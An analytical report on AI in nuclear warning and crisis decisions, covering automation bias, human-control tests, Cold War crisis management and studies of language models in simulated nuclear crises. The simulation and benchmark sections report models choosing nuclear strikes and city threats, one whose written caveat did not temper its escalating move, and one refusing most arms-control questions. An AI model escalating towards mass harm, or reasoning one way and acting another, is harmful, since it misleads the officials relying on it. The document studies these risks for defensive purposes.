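Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A missile-warning officer would make this error by overlooking a real launch that was visible on another display but that the software had not flagged. In an error of commission, people act on a machine's bad advice, as the officer would by reporting an attack because the software had confirmed one, although the radar showed nothing.

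In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which some participants did a monitoring task with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others did it unaided. The unaided group did better. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully accurate indicators.

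Better software may make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the formula, lowering w could raise a. If a new version makes half as many mistakes but staff become twice as likely to accept each one, e stays the same.

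People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Time pressure could make either error more likely. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. People in a hurry rely more on the fast kind, which uses rules of thumb such as "the computer is usually right" or "the computer is always crying wolf". Software that detects launches sooner could relieve some of that pressure, so the net effect of AI on judgement depends partly on whether it leaves people more or less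 time to decide, as discussed in the previous section.

### What West Point cadets did with bad advice

Few experiments have tested soldiers for automation bias. Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had answered the same survey in 2022.

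Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten timed rounds, with ten or seven seconds to look. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

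The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its recommendation about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and experience with AI. The study also gives figures of 3.9 and 9 per cent, which are lower because they include rounds in which the advice was right.

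The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human. The public responded almost equally to both levels of testing. In separate questions, cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI but less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

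Being a cadet seems to have helped people resist bad advice, but the study can't establish why. All West Point cadets learn about AI and about military decisions. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it because people were not assigned to it at random. The cadets also knew more about AI, and they answered three years later, when AI tools were far more common. Yet once the researchers took account of who was a cadet, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow bad advice.

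The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so part of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. The gap in bias remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

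The study found no difference in algorithm aversion between the groups. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds and the public in 45 per cent. These figures probably overstate the distrust. They are based on about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with any AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with people's first answers and people had no reason to change them.

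The most useful finding for nuclear warning is that bad advice misled one group less than half as often as another. A military can therefore hope to reduce a by choosing and training its staff well. But the experiment tested only errors of commission and was not designed to isolate the effect of haste. Unlike an officer judging a possible nuclear attack, the cadets also had a guide showing what to look for and much less to fear from being wrong.

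### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first (the automation bias period), then too little (the trust gap period), until experience makes their expectations realistic (the calibrated period). The first two periods bring opposite nuclear dangers, and the third reduces both.

In the automation bias period, militaries may hand early-warning tasks to software that isn't ready, or take chances in a crisis because they trust AI surveillance too much. Horowitz thinks this period is the most dangerous for strategic stability. His examples include the American Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. False confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to the resulting deaths.

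In the trust gap period, the danger is that staff will disregard software that could expose a false warning in time. Horowitz compares this with Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to repeating and breech-loading ones that already worked well.

Both mistakes become less likely in the calibrated period. Horowitz does not think perfect calibration is always best, because in missile warning slightly too little trust might be a useful protection against automation bias.

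Organisations need not go through the stages in order. An accident can turn an organisation against a technology it had begun to use well, and people in the same organisation may be at different stages. In earlier research, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence. A confident general who has used a chatbot for a month may therefore be more dangerous than one who has never used one.

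Warning staff will also find it harder than most users of AI to judge how much to trust the software, because people learn this by seeing how often a machine turns out to be right. Staff see many real launches, including tests and conventional attacks, so they can learn how well software recognises a missile, but they have never seen it judge a large nuclear attack. If the supplier replaces the software every year, their experience may also be of a version they no longer use.

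### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Deferring to a machine would matter less if the machine gave cautious advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three language models behaved in simulated nuclear crises: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all.

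The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options based on the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", a ranking of moves by severity. The options ran from complete surrender through protests, conventional attacks and limited nuclear strikes to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their scores. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear move more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

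The best-known result is a figure of 95 per cent, which Singer's AI Frontiers commentary gave as the share of crises in which the models resorted to nuclear weapons. Payne uses the figure for two different measures. One is the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The other is the share in which at least one side reached the level he calls tactical nuclear use. This second measure covers every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two worded as threats to destroy cities, so it does not count only nuclear strikes.

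The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached three levels.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini reached all-out attack once, by deliberate choice. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened a slightly less extreme choice. None of the models picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest move any of them made was to return to its pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

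GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with deadlines. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won six of the eight with deadlines. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but concluded that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Deadlines hardly changed the average severity of the other two models' moves.

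These deadlines limited the number of turns the models had before a loss became final. They did not shorten the time to think, as a president's deadline would. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed from one another in other ways. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to warnings like that as much as to the deadline. Either way, a model that seems restrained in an ordinary test may not be restrained when it is told that it has one last chance.

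The rules also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe move gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. The scoring ignored how many people would have died. A human trying to win might also have escalated and seen little point in making concessions. The results show that these models will pursue a nuclear victory in a game that rewards it, but not how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a government that wanted above all to avoid a war.

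In one game against itself, Claude's reasoning included a warning that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, yet on the same turn it threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. Human advisers who voice such a doubt often recommend something milder because of it, so people who read a model's explanation may assume that its caveat has already tempered its advice.

### The same question, asked five times

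*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. The study, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. About half were crises, in which the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 questions, and the researchers put each one to every model five times.

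In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use made up from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached at least a limited nuclear strike in all its games with deadlines but almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, so the difference must come largely from the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 reached that level in 86 per cent of Payne's games, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The newer version may be more restrained, but the change of test could also explain the whole difference. Neither study included any model released since the middle of 2026, so it is unclear whether the latest models behave differently.

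The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not know this, and one who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model gave it. A model that recommends a nuclear option one time in five has about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

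A consistent model can still give bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most consistent model in a crisis, chose both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model. It also refused to cooperate in 69 per cent of its arms-control answers, so a model that looks restrained on one subject may not be on another.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some such differences may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear policies. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers rose significantly for three of the eight models, by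 between four and eight percentage points.

### From a simulated adviser to a real leader

The West Point study shows how people respond to bad advice about aircraft, while the simulations show what models choose when no person is involved. Neither shows whether a leader in a nuclear crisis would follow a model that recommended a nuclear threat. The leader might reject the recommendation at once, or staff might remove it first. The recommendation might also have more influence than anyone noticed, by making a large conventional attack look moderate.

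Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to human players, so it is hard to say whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. The closest comparison they cite is a war game between the United States and China, run by Max Lamparth and others without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

A government would also add its own instructions, secret documents and other software to the models the researchers tested, and any of these additions could change the advice. Even the language a model reasons in may matter. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

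A fixed list of options can make a model look cruder than it is. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a small sample of crisis questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the subjects, the alternatives the models wrote mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Kimball fears that machine-made lists of options will leave out creative ways to end a crisis, but whether they do may depend partly on how officials put the question.

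These tests are better at ruling a tool out than at approving one. If a model gives different answers to the same question about nuclear war, it is unsuitable as an adviser, whatever a leader would have done with its answers. Passing the tests shows only that a model behaves well in the situations the testers thought of.

### When generated scenarios change what each side expects

A language model could distort judgement even if nobody asked it what to do. Military planners use scenarios to prepare for surprises, and a model can write hundreds of them in an afternoon. According to one argument from 2026, such scenarios could make escalation seem normal and then help to bring it about.

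Suppose that in the island quarrel, A's planners ask a model for 500 ways the dispute might develop, and B launches a surprise nuclear attack in 100 of them. That number depends on the model's training and the wording of the request, and is not evidence of how likely B is to attack. But planners who have read 100 vivid accounts of an attack may start to find one plausible. In the earlier sensor example, raising a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 0.01 to 1 per cent made the same warning seem 91 per cent likely to be real, instead of 9 per cent. Reading the scenarios could have the same effect, even though nobody has learned anything new about B.

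The scenarios could also affect how A reads B's behaviour. In 2025 Iran responded to American air strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar, but took care to avoid casualties. People who knew the background could see this as a way of ending the exchange. Software that matched events to scenarios might have recorded only that Iran had attacked an American base.

A might then put its submarines to sea as a precaution. If B's planners have read their own scenarios in which A disperses its submarines before a first strike, they may put B's missiles on higher alert. A's planners will see that their scenarios predicted this too. Each side now has apparent evidence that its model was right, but the models helped produce the behaviour they predicted.

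Generated scenarios may lean towards escalation. Models learn from written material, and much more has been written about wars and near-wars than about crises that officials settled quietly.

So far this is a theory illustrated with invented cases, and nobody has shown it happening inside a government. People have also talked themselves into war without software, as they did with the mobilisation plans of 1914. AI adds a large number of polished scenarios, and perhaps false agreement if several offices consult similar models and take the matching results as independent confirmation. The process could also work in the other direction if planners asked the same model for 500 ways the quarrel might end peacefully, or for every harmless reason B might have for moving its missiles. The danger is greatest if they ask only about attacks and then treat the share of scenarios that include an attack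 as the probability of one.

### A practical test of human control

Whether human control is real depends on what the person in charge can do. At each point where someone approves or passes on a machine's output, one can ask whether that person can see contrary evidence, reject the advice without penalty, and take longer to decide.

In the harder rounds of the West Point experiment, some of the aircraft's features were hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias because participants could not always check the advice. An officer whose screen shows only "attack, 97 per cent confidence" is in a similar position. To check that advice, the officer needs to see what each satellite and radar has reported, including those that have detected nothing, and whether the reports all passed through the same computer. A written explanation from the software is a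 poor substitute for this evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that people rely on machines more wisely when the design encourages them to verify the output, and that some kinds of explanation can increase misplaced trust.

Penalties for rejecting advice can be obvious, like the reprimand Petrov received, or built into routine. If an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a report to reject it, tired officers will tend to accept. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation may instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. In that case the commanders who wrote the procedures made the mistake, and training the officers better would not correct it.

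One test of whether an officer can take longer to decide is what happens if they do nothing. If the system passes its assessment up the chain after 30 seconds of silence, the officer can object but has no time to think. If it waits for approval, the officer can use all the time the missile's flight allows, though nobody can extend that time. A president considering a launch on warning therefore has real control only if the options include waiting, with an explanation of what forces would survive the attack.

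Commanders can check the answers with drills. They can plant wrong recommendations among the right ones, without telling the staff which are which, and compare how often people accept each kind. To test for errors of omission, they can leave a simulated launch visible on the radar display but remove the software's alert. Repeating the drill with half as much time to decide would show how much haste matters, which the West Point study did not show.

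The drills need to include many planted errors. A crew that normally accepts 14 per cent of wrong recommendations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all the errors in a drill with 20. If a crew caught all the errors in a drill with 100, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that it normally accepts no more than about 3 per cent. A warning crew could work through that many over a series of training shifts, but a president could not. A judgement about the president's control therefore has to rest mainly on what the briefing shows, who is free to disagree, and whether the procedure allows a decision to wait.

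## Planning responses to a warning that do not worsen the crisis

The argument's fifth claim is that deterrence needs crisis management alongside it. A government can do part of this without anyone else's agreement, by deciding in advance what it will do as soon as a warning arrives and what it will put off until it understands the warning better.

### Seven requirements from the Cuban crisis

In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers argued over whether to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba or blockade the island. From accounts of that argument, George (1967), in *Presidential Control of Force*, drew seven requirements for using force in a crisis:

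1. The president authorises each military step and can change the plan as events unfold.
2. Each step makes the president's aim clear, without suggesting that it is larger or smaller than it is.
3. Each step is likely to work while using small forces and doing little unintended damage.
4. No step gives the opponent an urgent reason to escalate.
5. Military steps fit together with diplomacy.
6. Pauses between steps give the opponent time to read the signals and reply.
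7. Nothing looks like the start of a large war.

The air strike at first seemed a quick, "surgical" way to remove the missiles. But planners found that they would also have to bomb airfields, air defences and warhead stores, and that some missiles might survive and be fired at American cities. Robert Kennedy later said that an estimate of 25,000 Cuban civilian deaths had helped turn his brother against the strike. George concluded that it failed five of the seven requirements.

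The blockade had little support at first, mainly because it was slow and gave the Soviets time to finish their missiles. But the slow pace also let Kennedy approve each step separately and gave both sides time to think. Even before Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, the blockade left Khrushchev a way out, since he could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. George thought the blockade met four of the requirements, though he had doubts about how clearly it showed American resolve and whether it might provoke escalation.

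One crisis that ended well is a weak basis for general rules, and George relied heavily on accounts by Kennedy's aides. He also warned that circumstances had favoured success. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) applied the same requirements to a case that ended badly. In October 1950 President Truman told General Douglas MacArthur to keep fighting in North Korea, even against major Chinese units, as long as MacArthur thought he had a reasonable chance of success. Chinese troops attacked in late October and early November, then broke contact. They may have been giving Washington time to reconsider, but nobody knows. MacArthur took the lull as a sign that China might be withdrawing or had limited aims, and he resumed his advance. A huge Chinese offensive then forced the longest retreat in American military history.

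Washington had begun seeking a negotiated settlement while its general was still advancing. George and his co-authors say this violated four of the requirements: there was no pause, the fighting did not fit the diplomacy, the signals conflicted, and the advance gave China an urgent reason to escalate.

### What machine speed does to these requirements

Faster operations make presidential control and pauses the hardest to maintain. A president can personally approve a blockade and then the boarding of a particular ship, but not each of the 80 targets an hour that an operator can approve with Project Maven. The president has to issue a general rule and let others apply it, as Truman did with MacArthur. If software applies the rule, it may make many mistakes before anyone in Washington notices.

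Armed forces already follow rules of this kind for much of what they do in a crisis. In their chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart, Cimbala and Lowther quote a later warning by George that many complex standing orders take effect as a crisis intensifies, and that leaders may not know about all of them. At the tensest point of the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on a scheduled mission strayed into Soviet airspace, and both sides sent up fighters. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defences might have taken the plane for a bomber or for a spy plane preparing the way for an attack. Nobody has fully explained why the mission went ahead. Governments could reduce this danger by listing, in peacetime, every order that takes effect automatically at each level of alert and marking those whose effects a rival could see.

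A pause has to be long enough for the slowest important part of the other side, usually its leadership, to respond. Ten minutes is plenty for country B's software to analyse country A's last move, but B's leaders may not have met by then. Fast operations can also make A's signals harder to interpret. If A makes 50 small moves in an hour, B has to guess which ones A's president meant it to notice, and so many moves may look like the start of a large war.

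AI could make it easier to meet the requirement that force be accurate and limited. It could also compare proposed moves with those the president has approved, and hold back any that do not match.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between time pressure that comes from the situation, such as a missile's flight time, and pressure that an organisation creates by expecting people to keep up with its machines. Its example of the second kind is the Israeli military's alleged use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that the number of proposed targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that staff felt judged by how many they produced. One source reported normally spending about 20 seconds checking each person the software had marked. If these accounts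 are accurate, commanders created the pressure and could have relieved it by changing what they rewarded.

### Warning can outrun understanding

A government with plenty of time may still act before it knows what is happening. In his RSIS commentary, Phua distinguishes warning (detecting unusual activity) from understanding (knowing why it is happening). Software can detect and classify unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still have to weigh possible motives, consult allies and consider how their own actions will look.

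Leaders often act on a warning before they are confident they understand it. If B's missiles are moving and A's leaders don't know why, they may reasonably think a limited precaution is safer than doing nothing. They might deploy ships to keep their options open, send up more surveillance aircraft, consult allies or make a firm statement. B may see the ships as preparation for an attack, the aircraft as a search for targets and the consultations as a coalition forming against it. The statement may make it harder for A to compromise. A's leaders then have to respond to B's reaction as well as to the original warning.

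More accurate software would not remove this danger, because a correct warning creates the same pressure to act. Phua points out that NATO's AI strategy and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons deal with reliability, accountability and human judgement. A military could follow both and still make a visible move too early.

A visible precaution also makes later evidence harder to interpret. Suppose A's leaders think there is a 1 per cent chance that B is preparing to attack, and they are watching to see whether B puts more missile units on alert. If B would do this in 50 per cent of cases when preparing an attack but only 5 per cent otherwise, seeing it should raise their estimate to about 9 per cent. Now suppose A has already sent its submarines to sea. B might alert the same units in 40 per cent of cases simply because it is afraid. The same observation should then raise the estimate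 only to about 1.2 per cent. Leaders who forget how their own move has affected B will still think the figure is 9 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

The historical evidence for such a spiral is mixed. Phua cites the alarms of 1983 and 1995, in which people paused to reassess a warning, but these offer little evidence that precautions make things worse. Able Archer, NATO's annual exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, is a closer match. According to Cimbala and Lowther, the Soviet Union and its allies responded to the November 1983 exercise with an unprecedented surge of intelligence collection and many more reconnaissance flights. An American presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that Soviet leaders had thought a US first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of a training exercise. But NATO did not raise its own alert in reply, so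 the case shows only half of the spiral.

Phua recommends that governments write procedures that separate five kinds of response: internal alerting, reversible readiness, visible military movements, public signalling and alliance commitments. Before choosing a response, they should ask four questions. Can others see it? Can the government reverse it if later information changes the assessment? Does it create a commitment that would be hard to undo? Does it narrow the government's later options before it is confident about what is happening?

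### A warning during exercises around Taiwan

Suppose China is holding a large exercise around Taiwan, and an American AI system reports with 92 per cent confidence that Chinese missile units are behaving unusually. Mobile launchers have left three bases where they stayed during earlier exercises. The launchers' missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

Officers should first establish what the 92 per cent refers to. Here it is the system's confidence that the activity differs from earlier exercises, not the probability of an attack, which could be far lower.

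Unusual missile activity may be part of a new kind of exercise. UA.News' *Tajwan* relays a Taipei Times report that China held a large unannounced exercise, involving more than 100 naval and coastguard vessels at one point, shortly before the 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen. An anonymous Taiwanese security official said a Chinese submarine had fired an intercontinental ballistic missile from the Yellow Sea towards inland China. If that is true, even a long-range missile launch can be part of an exercise, and the missile's direction matters more than the launch itself.

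China might also be moving its launchers to protect them. In June 2026 Taiwan fired rockets into the Taiwan Strait for the first time from American-made mobile launchers (Associated Press, *Taiwan fires rockets in China’s direction from a U.S.-supplied mobile launching system*, 2026). One vehicle moved into position and fired within three minutes of receiving the order. Taiwan meant to show how it would resist an invasion, but a Chinese commander might respond by dispersing missiles that such weapons could hit. American analysts should therefore check what Taiwan's forces, and their own, were doing just before the launchers moved.

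How sure leaders need to be before taking a precaution depends on the harm it would do if they were wrong. Let b be the loss that a step would prevent if an attack were coming, and h the harm it would cause if no attack were coming. The step is worth taking when the probability of an attack is above

h / (b + h).

If b is 100 and h is 1, leaders should act once the probability reaches about 1 per cent. If h is 25 instead, they should wait until it reaches 20 per cent. Nobody could measure these quantities precisely, but planners who have to write down a value for h are less likely to assume that a precaution does no harm.

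The table scores five possible American responses on Phua's four questions, with 0 for no problem, 1 for some problem and 2 for a serious problem. The scores and the evidence required are illustrative. The responses are listed in the order leaders should take them.

| Response | Visible | Hard to reverse | Committing | Narrows options | Total | Evidence that should unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
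| Internal alerting: call in China specialists and check the original images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The AI report alone |
| Reversible readiness: recall submarine crews but keep the submarines in port | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | A source that does not rely on the same software confirms the movement, and specialists find nothing like it in past exercises |
| Public signalling: describe the activity and ask for an explanation, without a threat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | The launchers stay out after the exercise should have ended, and China has not explained why |
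| Visible movement: send the submarines to sea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Two independent kinds of evidence fit an attack better than an exercise, such as warheads leaving storage and troops boarding landing ships |
| Alliance commitment: promise jointly with Japan to use force if China attacks Taiwan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Strong evidence that China has decided to attack, after leaders have heard the best case against that conclusion |

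Phua does not put his five kinds of response in order. Here the public statement comes before the submarines sail because it can explain their departure, which helps meet George's requirement that military steps fit with diplomacy. This works only if the statement contains no threat. A public ultimatum would score 2 on every question and belong beside the alliance commitment.

Recalling the crews early gives leaders more time to decide whether to take the more dangerous step of sending the submarines to sea. Suppose an attack could come 24 hours after the AI report, and the submarines normally need 18 hours to get to sea. The president would have to order them out within six hours. If recalling the crews cuts the preparation to eight hours, the president can wait 16 hours, which adds ten hours of decision time. China would see little more than extra cars outside a naval base. But crews cannot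 stay ready indefinitely, which is why recalling them scores 1 for narrowing later options.

Each precaution should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, unless someone with authority renews it. Otherwise precautions pile up, because officials take a personal risk by cancelling one but not by leaving it in place. Submarines already at sea are an exception, since recalling them on a timer could expose them just as the danger grew.

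The alliance commitment is the hardest response to place in the table. A promise to defend an ally deters best if the rival hears it before deciding to attack, and by the time the evidence is strong, the rival may already have decided. A government that intends to defend an ally should therefore say so in peacetime. The last row then applies only to new promises that leaders are tempted to make under pressure.

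The United States also can't control the pace of a crisis alone. *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) reports that officials expect constant Chinese air and naval operations to leave Taiwan's forces less time to respond in a crisis. Taiwan might therefore take a visible step while Washington is still checking its images. A rival could also exploit a delay it knows is coming.

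### Protecting judgement when there are only minutes

These steps suit a warning that develops over hours or days. If the warning is of missiles already in flight, leaders can do little except launch or wait, and how well they choose depends mostly on preparations made long before. A government can make six of these preparations on its own.

The first measure is to keep the sensors independent. American warning staff already compare satellites with radar, but if one AI program processes data from both, an error in it could make both falsely show an attack, as the war-game simulation did in 1979. In an earlier example, two independent sensors each gave a false warning in 0.1 per cent of periods, and a peacetime warning from both meant about a 50 per cent chance of a real attack. Suppose 1 per cent of each sensor's false warnings come from a shared program that makes both report an attack.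 Simultaneous false warnings would then be about 11 times as common, and the chance that a warning from both was real would fall to about 8 per cent. Staff therefore need to see each sensor's data before the shared software processes it.

The software should also show its uncertainty and the most plausible innocent explanations for the warning. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI will give nuclear decision makers more time, because checking its output could use up whatever time it saves. Users can't tell from a high test score which warnings will be wrong. The software may make mistakes that no person would, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. Their argument is sound, but they don't measure how long checking takes, which depends partly on how the software displays its output.

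A good display could help staff check a warning faster. For a warning like the one Petrov received, it might show five apparent launches, list sunlight as the most likely harmless cause, and give the time by which radar should detect the missiles if they are real. Amoroso and colleagues also want systems to slow people down when they make the gravest judgements and to flag situations where staff may rely too heavily on the machine. In missile warning, any deliberate delay would have to be very short.

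Every briefing to a president should describe the option to wait in as much detail as the options to attack. Amoroso and colleagues cite Kahneman's finding that people tend to judge by the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. A president who sees three attack plans and hears only a passing mention of waiting will probably compare only the attack plans. The briefing should list the forces that would survive an incoming attack, and explain how the president could still give them orders and what new evidence would arrive in the next few minutes.

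Someone should be assigned to argue against the leading interpretation. In mid-November 1950 Truman's three chief advisers (the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs) were all alarmed by how widely MacArthur had spread his forces. George quotes the political scientist Richard Neustadt on why none of them told the president: "No one went to Truman because everyone thought someone else should go." Each adviser had a reason to think it was another's responsibility, an excuse that a named dissenter would not have.

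AI may give an officer another reason to keep quiet. Amoroso and colleagues note that someone who wrongly overrides the machine may be blamed personally, while someone who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. A formal duty to object gives the officer some protection. During a missile warning, the dissenter might have time for only one question, such as what the sensors should show if the attack were real. The role could matter much more in a slower crisis. Cimbala and Lowther think that advocates of an air strike and invasion of Cuba might have won the argument in 1962 if there had been less time and if Kennedy had not deliberately arranged the discussion to bring out alternatives.

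Removing launch on warning from military plans would free the most time for a decision. Cimbala and Lowther quote Bruce Blair, who objected in 1993 that rapid reaction "cuts short the learning time needed to match perception with reality". A president could announce that the United States would never launch on warning, but this would mean little if crews still trained for it and the briefing still included the option. A state can safely remove the option only if enough of its weapons and command links would survive an attack.

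Crews and leaders should rehearse false alarms. Officers who practise launching on warning, as Blair did, also need to practise deciding that a convincing warning is false and standing down. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that US Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office test nuclear AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software to see how it and its operators behave. Political leaders should join some of the rehearsals, because a president who has practised only choosing an attack may be slow to consider waiting.

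The table sets out the cost of each choice and how a government could tell that it was no longer working.

| Design choice | Existing practice or proposal | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | The United States already compares satellites with radar; a route around shared AI is a proposal | Extra equipment, and minutes spent waiting for radar | Both displays make the same mistake in a test |
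| Output with uncertainty and rival explanations | Mostly a proposal, though the Pentagon has requested confidence scores for one new tool | Time to read it, and a risk that staff dismiss a real attack | Warnings marked 90 per cent are right far more or less often than that, or the explanations never vary |
| Waiting in every briefing | A president can already wait; requiring a full account of that option is a proposal | Perhaps a minute of the briefing | Nobody chooses it in any exercise |
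| Named dissenter | Proposal | Time, and friction with commanders | The objections never change a decision in drills, or dissenters miss out on promotion |
| No launch on warning | Proposal; the United States keeps the option and Russia probably plans to use it | More land-based missiles lost in a real attack, and possibly weaker deterrence | Crews still practise it, or fewer weapons and command links would survive |
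| Rehearsed false alarms | Proposal | Staff time, and a risk that a drill enters the live system, as in 1979 | Crews can tell the drills from real alarms, or leaders always send deputies |

American law already covers part of this. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That protects the last step, after the president has decided, but it doesn't require the briefing to include a harmless explanation for the warning or the option to wait.

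Some of the six choices depend on others. Radar confirmation is of little use if the president must decide before it arrives, and a dissenter who sees only the AI's conclusion has no evidence with which to challenge it. A government could add the option to wait and appoint a dissenter within months, since neither needs new equipment. Separating the sensor data would take longer, but it is cheaper to do while engineers are still replacing NC3's old analogue parts than after they have built everything around one program.

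## Setting up agreements and channels between nuclear rivals

Even a well-prepared government needs some evidence that its rival holds. Only B can say for certain whether it meant to fire a missile, or whether one of its units moved by mistake. Since 1963, Washington and Moscow have set up several ways to share such information, and other rivals have copied some of them. More recently, several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of their weapons. The argument's fifth claim depends partly on whether these channels would work, and whether states would keep these promises, in a crisis that AI had helped to cause.

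### Four arrangements from the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. The line began as a set of teleprinters, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Its designers chose text because leaders on a voice call might mishear each other or reply before the interpreter had finished.

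The line proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft to help it while the Soviet navy was watching the carriers. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were for, which Soviet radar could not have shown even if it tracked where they were heading.

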